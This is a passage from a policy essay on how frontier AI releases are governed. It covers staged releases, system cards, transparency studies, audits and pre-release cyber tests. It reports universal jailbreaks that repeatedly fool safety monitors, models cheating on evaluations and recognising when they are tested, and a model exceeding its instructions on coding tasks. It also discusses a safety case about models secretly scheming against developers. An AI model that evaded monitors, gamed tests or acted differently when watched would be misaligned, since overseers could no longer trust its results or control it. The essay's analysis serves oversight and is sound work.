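| Chwalisz | Which uses of AI are desirable | Not specified, but she objects to purely advisory exercises |
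| Frazier | How models behave, by choosing among written constitutions | A condition of federal contracts |
| Cooper | How a model works and in which settings companies deploy it | Researchers would still have to work out how to build the decisions into development |

None of these proposals would have the public vote on whether to release a particular model, such as GPT-5.6. Cooper's comes closest, because a group that decides where a company may deploy a model could presumably block deployment everywhere. Under Frazier's plan, a company could adopt a publicly chosen constitution and still decide for itself when to release a model with dangerous hacking skills.

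The argument about values is also incomplete. Engineers have no special authority to choose for everyone, but elected legislatures already exist to make such choices. Frazier replies that many Americans distrust Congress and that lawmakers move too slowly. That is a fair criticism of Congress, but a council of 100 strangers would also have to earn people's trust.

### Releases that cannot be undone

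The third argument for early debate is that some AI releases cannot be reversed, unlike a speed limit, which a city can lower as an experiment and raise again if it dislikes the result. Open-weight models are the clearest case, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

A limited release can become permanent by accident. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). If a developer plans to spend months learning from a small release, a leak may make the model widely available before those months are up.

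Unlike an open-weight model, a model that runs only on a company's own computers can be withdrawn. Later in 2026, for example, a US government order took two Anthropic models offline. Withdrawal stops further use, but it does not undo an attack that has already happened. The case for public debate before release is therefore much stronger for open-weight models, and for abilities that could do enormous damage in a short time, than for a modest update to a chatbot.

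Supporters of early debate can cite irreversibility as a reason to hold the debate before release, but they need the arguments about consent and values to show why ordinary people should take part. If irreversibility were the only concern, a regulator could be cautious on the public's behalf.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for releasing a series of steadily more capable models and learning from each before releasing the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, to arrive gradually, and that the best way to make the next system safe is therefore to learn from the current one. If AGI instead arrived in one sudden jump, according to the document, today's systems would offer little practice, and developers should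 treat them with great caution.

OpenAI argues that experts have mostly been wrong about AI, so nobody can plan its use in advance. In an earlier essay on preparing for AGI, it said that gradual release lets people experience the benefits and drawbacks and decide together what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, any new harm should be limited, and the company can correct its mistakes before they become disastrous. Looking back on its first ten years, OpenAI described releasing early versions so that people could "form intuitions".

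The argument for learning from gradual release has some merit. A person asked in 2021 how schools should deal with essay-writing software would have had little evidence to draw on, but by 2024 most teachers could have answered from experience. People also find uses and faults that a company's own staff would not think of.

Sam Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, adds that society and technology take time to change each other, and that key decisions about AI should be made democratically rather than by AI labs alone. OpenAI's earlier essay likewise called for "public consultation for major decisions". OpenAI therefore does not reject public debate, and in April 2026 it hosted a discussion of why the debate on superintelligence should begin immediately. But it expects people to learn most of what they need for such a debate from models already released.

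The case for gradual release is weak where it assumes that progress will come in small enough steps. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, objects that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence depends on unproven assumptions. MIRI wants OpenAI to take responsibility for proving them. If the risks come to outweigh the benefits, OpenAI allows for limiting a model to trusted users or a restricted setting, or releasing only tools that the model has developed.

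### GPT-2: four releases in nine months

OpenAI traces its strategy to GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write several fairly coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. OpenAI had trained four sizes of the model and at first published only the smallest.

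| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A research paper | No score given |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | A report and a model agreement for sharing with researchers | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a tool for detecting GPT-2's text | 6.91 |

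The scores come from a survey by Cornell University, one of four research partners that studied the model before its full release. Credibility rose by 0.19 points from the third version to the fourth, compared with 0.65 from the second to the third. The smaller gain made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest version, because it would be only slightly more convincing than a model people already had. Gradual release worked here as its supporters describe, with evidence from one step informing the next.

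Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of text from the largest version, which is not enough for use on its own. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones. It would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so only about one in six flagged articles would be machine-written. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a practical system would need accuracy of at least 99.9%.

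OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse over the nine months. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report that staff monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse but little sign that they could carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this method would probably miss skilled criminals and governments. This seriously limits what can be learned from release, because the most capable attackers are the least likely to discuss their plans in public.

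The delay also gained less time than it might seem, because by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, then a student, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy could no longer protect a model that OpenAI had already described and partly released, since determined people could rebuild it.

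Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who worked on language mostly disliked how OpenAI handled the model's release, and that critics thought GPT-2 was nothing special and accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, found that people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set standards for publishing risky research.

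This was the kind of public argument OpenAI had meant to start. In May 2019, the company said staged release was meant to give people time to assess the models, discuss their effects on society and study what happened after each step (OpenAI, 2019). It consulted researchers, activists, members of Congress and businesses that disinformation might target. It did not convene a cross-section of the public, but outsiders had nine months to discuss the model before its full release.

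Altman now calls the original worry "misplaced". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* had already presented GPT-2 as an example of excessive caution. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, who worked on the release, accused it of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way", Fortune (2025) reported. The record from 2019 supports Brundage. OpenAI released the model in steps because it did not know how people would use it, and it learned that misuse was rare partly by doing so. The absence of the feared harm does not show that the precaution was a mistake.

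### Claude Mythos Preview: first access for defenders

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The company announced in *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) that it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had a comparable tool.

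Anthropic made this decision itself. No law required it, and the company stresses in the model's system card that its own safety framework did not require it either. Anthropic had judged the catastrophic risks to be low under that framework, so a less cautious management could have released the same model without breaking the company's rules.

Anthropic briefed senior people across the US government before the Mythos preview rollout, including staff at CISA and CAISI, a company official told Bloomberg, whose report the Miami Herald carried as *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*. About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI safety by phone with the heads of leading technology companies, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Anthropic also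 let outside groups, including government bodies, test the model.

Congress heard more in mid-May, more than a month after the announcement, when Anthropic briefed the House Homeland Security Committee (Washington Technology, *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*, 2026). The general public had no part in the decision and had learned of the model only through a data leak in March.

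Anthropic's choice of who got access first was about more than engineering. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA, which helps protect banks and power plants, did not have the model, although the NSA was using it. In June, Defense One (2026) still described CISA's access as expected soon. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that power, water and healthcare had not been well represented in the first group. For two months, a large software company had better protection against this kind of attack than many hospitals and water suppliers. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since a fix to widely used software also protects the hospitals that run it. But patients might reasonably want a say in who is protected first.

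*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests letting a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, decide who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access for writing a critical report. Such a board could include members of the public, though the proposal is mainly about getting a wide range of testers.

The restriction did some good. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A Bloomberg editorial, *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), praised the process as public-spirited. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a small group of unauthorised users got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

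The period of restriction was also short. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release of Mythos-level abilities. Outsiders had a week to respond to that statement before Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, as Fortune (2026) reported. Fable 5 did pass requests on some cybersecurity and biology topics to a weaker model, so the public did not get everything the partners had.

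### Whether a debate would have had facts and time

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. A public debate in that period would have had to deal with thousands of unfixed flaws, and publishing their details would have helped attackers. People outside the company also could not try the model. This case is the best evidence for OpenAI's view that debate before release lacks facts.

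Yet the public could have discussed who should get access first, how long others should wait and who should choose without knowing the details of any flaw. Anthropic could have disclosed the model's general abilities, as it did in April, without those details. Another 63 days passed between the April announcement and the release of Fable 5. That would have been enough time for some kind of organised discussion, but not for Frazier's council, whose members would still have been in their three-month briefing.

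Debating each model separately would therefore be difficult unless a trained group already existed. The public could instead help set standing rules, for example that any model able to break into most computers must go to hospitals and utilities before general sale. Officials or an independent board would apply the rule when such a model appeared. This approach would suit the writers who want people to choose values, since values change more slowly than models. It would work less well for dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

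Delaying a release also helps only for a limited time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If one company waits for a public debate and its rivals do not, people will be debating a technology that is already on sale. The Statement's signatories avoid this problem by asking for a prohibition that covers everyone, which no single developer can impose.

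Fable 5 also provides limited evidence on whether people need to use a model in order to criticise it. Anthropic designed it to give weaker help to people working on frontier AI development, without telling them. Critics objected that users should either get the help they asked for or be told that they would not, and Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible, according to Fortune (2026). Supporters of gradual release can count this as a quick correction. But users could not see the restriction while using the model, and Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card, so anyone given that document a week earlier could have made the same objection before release.

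### A test population with no way to refuse

OpenAI writes that "we must test systems in the real world". Volunteers in a drug trial know they are in a trial and can leave at any time, and an ethics committee can stop the study if it goes badly. ChatGPT users have agreed to terms of service and can close their accounts. Cooper's schoolteacher has to deal with the results without having agreed to anything.

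The feedback that a company collects from users can miss other people affected by its model. Cooper points out that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the feedback tool let users approve or reject an answer and suggest a better one, but not discuss with others whether ChatGPT should be in schools at all. A pupil who gets a perfect essay will approve of it, and the company will record a success even though the teacher would disagree.

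The Collingridge dilemma applies here too, because by the time people know enough to object, refusing the technology may be too difficult. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to figures Landemore cites. OpenAI's gradual steps can limit the harm from each release, but they also make each new model harder to refuse, because it arrives as a minor improvement to a product people already use.

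OpenAI's defenders can answer that people have influenced its products by complaining, by leaving and by voting for politicians who regulate it. These powers are real, and California's laws show that voting works, but they are much better for changing how a company behaves than for reversing a release.

Iterative deployment also gives the public less experience as models become more dangerous. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump in ability than most earlier models, and its users were security teams at selected organisations. GPT-5.6 also went to trusted partners first. Limiting access is sensible if a model could do great damage, but then most people cannot "form intuitions" about the abilities that matter most. Someone would have to inform the public about those models in another way, and neither Altman's principles nor OpenAI's earlier essays explain how an informed public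 could say no to them.

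## What system cards tell outsiders and what they leave out

If only trusted partners can use a company's most dangerous models, everyone else has to judge them from documents. The most detailed of these is usually the system card. The GPT-5.6 card has 47 numbered figures and covers subjects from hacking to medical advice, but outsiders can check some parts of OpenAI's argument much better than others.

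### From model cards to system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a "model card" with each trained model. In a page or two, the card would explain what the model was for, how its developers had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. One of their example cards, for a program that detected smiles in photographs, listed separate error rates by age and gender.

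That format suited a program that did one task. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could do many, including writing code, answering medical questions and explaining chemistry, and its risks depended partly on the filters and rules around it. OpenAI published a "system card" of about 60 pages that covered both the model and its safeguards. More than 50 outside experts had tested GPT-4 for dangers, and the card showed harmful answers from an early version next to safer answers from the final one.

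OpenAI did not adopt its Preparedness Framework until December 2023, so readers of the GPT-4 card had no published threshold to compare the results with. They learned that OpenAI had found dangers and reduced them, but not what finding would have stopped the release. OpenAI also left the model's size, training data and computing power out of the technical report that came with the card.

The 2026 cards are longer, follow the companies' safety frameworks, and include some unflattering results. OpenAI disclosed that, not counting other safeguards, Sol handled the most dangerous biology requests safely 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.5 at 95.8%.

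The GPT-5.6 card includes some predictions. OpenAI replayed old ChatGPT conversations with Sol writing the last answer, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would break its rules on harassment. A prediction like this is valuable because later events can prove it wrong, but only OpenAI has the usage data needed to check it. OpenAI says it could not fairly check the forecasts in its GPT-5.5 card because it had since changed its method.

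### The argument inside a card

A good card lets a reader follow the developer's reasoning from a danger to a decision. The reasoning has seven links, and each one answers a question:

1. **Danger:** What harm could the model do, and who might use it to do that harm?
2. **Test:** What did the developer try in order to find out?
3. **Result:** What happened, and how often?
4. **Threshold:** What result would have led to a higher rating?
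5. **Safeguard:** What stands between a dangerous ability and someone who wants to misuse it?
6. **Residual risk:** How much danger remains with the safeguards in place?
7. **Decision:** Who judged that risk acceptable, and on what evidence?

Leaving one piece of information out of a system card can make the rest much less useful. For example, a score of 55% on a virology test means little to a reader who does not know what experts score or what the developer would have done at 70%.

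### The cyber section of the GPT-5.6 card

OpenAI starts with three catastrophes it wants to prevent: an attack on industrial control systems, an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar break-in at international banks. It believes criminal groups and mid-sized states cannot yet carry these out because they lack some of the necessary skill, money or staff. It then asks whether Sol would supply what they lack.

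Sol easily reached the High threshold. It scored 96.7% on 63 hacking puzzles that OpenAI had chosen because an earlier model rarely solved them. Terra and Luna also reached the threshold.

OpenAI has two definitions of Critical in cybersecurity. A model meets the first if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It meets the second if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

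OpenAI tested the first definition with the days-long search of real software described earlier. It treated a crash only as a lead, and accepted an attack as real only if a separate checking system confirmed its effect. Sol got further than GPT-5.5 on at least one flaw but never produced a complete attack. OpenAI attributes this to Sol being poor at judging which leads deserved more work. It applied the same conclusion to Terra and Luna because they had done worse than Sol on easier tests. That inference is reasonable, and any reader can follow it.

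The failed search is harder to assess because OpenAI does not name the software, beyond mentioning browsers, or give the number of projects and attempts or the computing power it used. It also does not say whether the version of Sol in this test still had its training to refuse dangerous requests, which could have held the model back.

A model with a 10% chance of breaking into any one target would fail against every target about 35% of the time if tested on 10, but only about 0.5% of the time if tested on 50. A complete failure is therefore weak evidence that the model can't break in if there were 10 targets, and strong evidence if there were 50. Readers of the card cannot tell which number is closer to what OpenAI used.

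The card contains less evidence on the second definition. The closest test was the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, which Sol completed in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Sol failed to finish another, somewhat better protected simulation. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but this does not establish how it would perform against a well-defended one.

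A reader who wanted to dispute the rating could start with the results from Irregular, the private security firm. Irregular set Sol 197 challenges on current commercial software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of them and discovered serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. These results and OpenAI's conclusion can both be true, even though they seem to conflict, because popular products are not always well defended. Sol solved none of the nine hardest challenges, and GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws. Still, the rating depends on the words "many", "hardened" and "critical", and OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as many, so a reader who thinks 19 successes are too many has no fixed number to appeal to.

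The account of residual risk is the least complete. On deliberately hard examples, OpenAI's monitoring missed about one dangerous cyber conversation in five. OpenAI replies that a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps. If the monitor missed each step 19.4% of the time, independently of the others, about one attempt in 3,600 would get through five steps undetected.

But with a universal jailbreak, the steps are far from independent, because a trick that fools the monitor once will probably fool it again. British testers found such jailbreaks in every round, including some that worked on long tasks. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the card gives no estimate of the remaining risk and no maximum acceptable level. OpenAI's leaders had a fuller internal report when they decided. Outsiders have good grounds to accept the High rating, but they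 have to rely partly on trust for the judgement that Sol was below Critical and safe enough to release.

### What studies of transparency have found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies' openness on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of a model after release. The average was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

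The fall exaggerates the change in disclosure, because the two editions measured different things. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team replaced many indicators, made several of those it kept harder to satisfy, and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. It also had to gather the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic. Some companies did disclose less, though. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

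The index also counts disclosures about energy, labour and data, so a high score does not mean that a company tests well for catastrophic risks. The index found that most companies published test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not rule out that a model had been trained on the answers.

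Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, publishing rankings will help more with the worst performers than with frontier companies.

The thresholds in a card come from the developer's safety framework, so a card based on a vague framework is hard to dispute. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new science.

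Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores rate written promises, so they may not match how careful a company is in practice. They are therefore a limited measure of safety, but they are still useful for judging accountability, because outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies define their risk levels and thresholds differently. Readers therefore cannot assume that equal ratings in two companies' cards mean equal danger.

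Companies also change their frameworks, often without making the changes clear. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these documents and compared the changes with what each company had announced. Companies fully announced 36% of the changes that mattered. For another 34%, they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed, and for 30% they gave no sign of a change. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not fully announce 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

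There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Zhu counted a commitment as weaker if it became stricter in one way and looser in another, which raises the share of weakenings. A Claude model helped with the first round of classification, although Anthropic was one of the companies studied, and no second person classified the changes independently. The gap between 70% and 52% appeared in seven of the eight revisions in which Zhu could compare the two, but it does not prove that companies hide bad news on purpose.

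Seven experts graded nine companies in July for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for assessing risks. For sharing information, Anthropic got a B+ and the other two got a B-. The experts used evidence from before 3 June, so they had not seen the GPT-5.6 card. The grades for sharing information also reflect the institute's own campaigning, because one indicator is whether a company endorsed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute organised.

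### Late and missing cards

In 2025 several large developers released models without first publishing a card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, describing it as experimental, and published a short card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August.

Reporting on the main models has since improved. California now requires large developers to publish a report by the time they release a model above the state's compute threshold. OpenAI published a first version of the GPT-5.6 card during the limited preview, and Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview even though it was not releasing the model to the public.

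The gaps are now more common in products built on these models. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for a user, often with access to email, files or a web browser. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had disclosed any safety tests of the agent itself. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent that can send emails and delete files can do harm that a chatbot cannot.

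Developers can also release a specialised version of a model before publishing its card. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for security work, with a rating of High and a promise to publish the card later, The Next Web reported. The model was meant for finding and exploiting software flaws, which gave outsiders a strong reason to want the card at release. California's law may have required one by then, depending partly on whether the Cyber version counts as a substantially modified model.

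### What users, researchers and regulators need

Even a timely and complete system card may not reach the people who use the model. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who make or advise on policy between October 2025 and April 2026. Of the users, 28% thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Only 29% of users had heard of system cards or used one, compared with 73% of builders.

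All three groups mainly wanted AI that was accurate and protected their privacy. They differed more over what information they thought was available. The survey asked people to rate the importance of 13 kinds of information, such as sources for an answer or the results of an independent audit, and to judge whether the tool they used provided each one. On a 100-point scale, the average gap between importance and availability was about 35 points for users and less than 20 for builders.

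Some of this gap reflects what people noticed rather than what companies had published. Almost a third of all respondents did not know whether independent audits were available. The sample was also not representative, since the team recruited many of the policymakers through personal contacts. The result still matters because information does not help users who cannot find it.

The information users wanted also depended on their task. When they imagined asking about an everyday matter, 12% chose the limits of a system's proper use as one of the three most useful things to know, compared with 44% when they imagined asking a health question. Developers can account for this difference with a short warning next to a medical answer, but not with a long card published on release day.

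In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI recommends that people supervise Sol on long coding tasks, because it sometimes goes beyond its instructions. Every programmer should see this advice, but it is in a technical section on simulations of internal use, where few customers will look for it. Simplifying the whole card would not solve the problem, because researchers need the technical detail and regulators need information that should not be public.

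| Reader | What they have to decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to trust an answer, share private information or leave an agent unsupervised | One page in plain language, plus warnings inside the product |
| Researcher | Whether the tests support the rating | Test methods, number of attempts, failures, examples and enough access to repeat some tests |
| Regulator | Whether the developer kept its promises, and whether to act | The unredacted reports, records of incidents and internal use, and the names of those who approved the release |

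A single document could still serve as the source for all three, as long as the shorter versions agree with it. Otherwise a company could reassure its users about a danger it had described frankly to the regulator.

None of these readers learns much about what happens after a model's release from its system card. In 2026, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 organisations and described the public data on the effects of their models as scattered and incomplete. Developers could fill part of this gap by comparing each card's predictions with what has happened six months later.

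### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

The best reason to withhold information is that it would help someone do harm. To test its safeguards, OpenAI wrote four scenarios for new kinds of biological threat and shared them with selected outside groups but not the public. That was sensible, because a detailed scenario could serve as a plan. Unfixed software flaws and some test questions also have to stay private.

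Trade secrets are a weaker reason for leaving things out. A rival could learn something from the size of a model or how its developer trained it, but very little from the number of software projects in a hacking test. Companies may also withhold information to protect themselves. Smith and colleagues list legal exposure, for example over copyright, among the reasons companies say little about training data. When a card leaves something out without explanation, readers cannot tell whether the company was protecting the public, its business or its reputation.

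Standard templates would make omissions easier to see. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin and colleagues (2025), lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability and gives examples of good reporting. Outsiders can use these criteria to grade a published card, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did with three reports from the spring of 2025. A similar list for cybersecurity could require developers to report the number of targets and attempts, which would fill the biggest gap in OpenAI's account of Sol.

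But a company can complete a reporting template and still have run a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, warns that developers may present a complete form as proof of rigorous testing. The answers may also be poor, so someone needs the power to reject them. The European Union already has a template for public summaries of training data. Most of the summaries graded in AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

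*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends making an open-weight model's card consistent with its licence and rules of use. A developer whose card called a model unsuitable for medical advice would also have to restrict that use in the licence. This makes selective claims harder to sustain, but it cannot reveal a danger that the developer has left out of all three documents.

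Marked redactions would show readers where something is missing. California's law allows developers to remove material that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. OpenAI follows the spirit of this rule by describing its card's safeguards section as a summary of a longer internal report. Labeling each gap, for example with "number of targets withheld for security reasons", would be more useful because readers could then challenge the reason.

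Zhu similarly proposes requiring companies to list every commitment they change in their safety frameworks. California requires companies to justify changes, but the justification can be general and need not list what the company removed. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of its main framework, so the requirement is evidently manageable.

**Giving a regulator the full system card** avoids most of the conflict between openness and security. European law already takes this approach. It works only if the regulator has enough expert staff to read the cards, and the public has to trust the regulator instead of the company. A regulator could earn some of that trust by publishing a short opinion on each card, including any disagreements with the developer.

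### How much assurance an outside review can give

Brundage and colleagues want audits in which company boards and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted one. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because "independently reviewed" can mean anything from a few days of testing to a search of the company's records.

AAL-1 was the best existing practice when the proposal was written in January 2026. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly draw conclusions about only one particular system. AAL-2, which the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to confidential information and covers the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

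METR's review of GPT-5.6 probably belongs near the bottom of this scale. Its main measurement of Sol's abilities was unreliable because Sol cheated on the tests unusually often. METR also had OpenAI's answers to a risk questionnaire. When it judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, it drew on other test results and on incident reports from the company. If OpenAI had left out an important incident, METR might not have known. However, OpenAI's card links to METR's full report, so readers can compare it with the company's summary.

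Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to list its assumptions and to lapse when one stops being true. OpenAI replaced the versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT a month after the July card, so an audit of the July models would not automatically have applied to the versions most people were using.

Outsiders without confidential access can still do some scrutiny if the developer publishes its safety argument. Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose card had been late. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company argued that a model secretly working against its developers could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

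Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months looking for weaknesses in DeepMind's safety case, and published the results as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. Two software changes did serious damage without anyone having to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software change cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

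The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model would succeed. Knight Capital's loss was also below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe financial harm. But the CrowdStrike incident shows that a single change can get past ordinary checks and do enormous damage, which is enough to put the premise in doubt.

Other parts of the safety case were too vague to test. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in it, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few researchers or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to release the model.

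### What a card must contain for an outsider to dispute it

- The harm in question, with a definition of how serious it must be and a list of related harms that the card does not cover.
- The exact version of the model in each test, the tools it had and whether its safeguards were on.
- The number of targets and attempts, the time and computing power allowed, and the failures as well as the successes.
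- The threshold, fixed before testing, and an example of a result that would have led to a higher rating.
- The outside testers' conclusions in their own words, with the access they lacked and any disagreement with the developer.
- How often the safeguards failed, which known weaknesses remain, and an estimate of the remaining risk with the reasoning behind it.
- A label on every redaction that gives the reason for it and names any outside body that has seen the full text.
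- Who approved the release, on what evidence, and what later discovery would make them reconsider.

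## Whether tests before release can measure the danger

Even a candid system card can be no better than the tests behind it. Voluntary review, compulsory audits and a power to block a release all assume that testers will find a serious danger before a model reaches the public. Results from 2026 support that assumption fairly well for hacking, but less well for biological weapons, where a test score is a poor guide to what a beginner could do, and for dangers that arise inside a company before any release.

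### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can break into networks of that kind, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. The testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools, or stopped it too soon.

Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens. Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a task, which also limits how much computing power it uses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in mid-2026 that raising this limit changed both the ability it measured and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. Two careful teams can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model because one allowed more tokens.

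A model's successes in tests need checking too. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that comes across the answer in the test environment has not shown that it could work it out. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, and AISI reported in April that an AI agent in a closed test environment had identified the institute by name.

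A claim that a model cannot do something is only as strong as the testers' efforts to make it succeed. If a model fails to complete a task in 20 hours with a particular set of tools, testers can report that as a finding, but any conclusion that the model cannot do the task is a guess based on it.

### The British test of December 2026

AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to get through without human help. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges had a weak route planted for models to find, but Zero Energy does not. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with a security firm and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre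 (NCSC) reviewed the design.

| Model | Release | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

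A model's test results can depend heavily on how long the tester lets it run. More than half of GPT-6 Astra's runs took over 40 hours, so if AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded the model as failing most of the time. AISI acknowledges that Sol, too, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

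Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. One was that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do without them, not what a member of the public could get them to do. This is still the right measure for some threats, because a thief who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and British testers had found ways past GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round.

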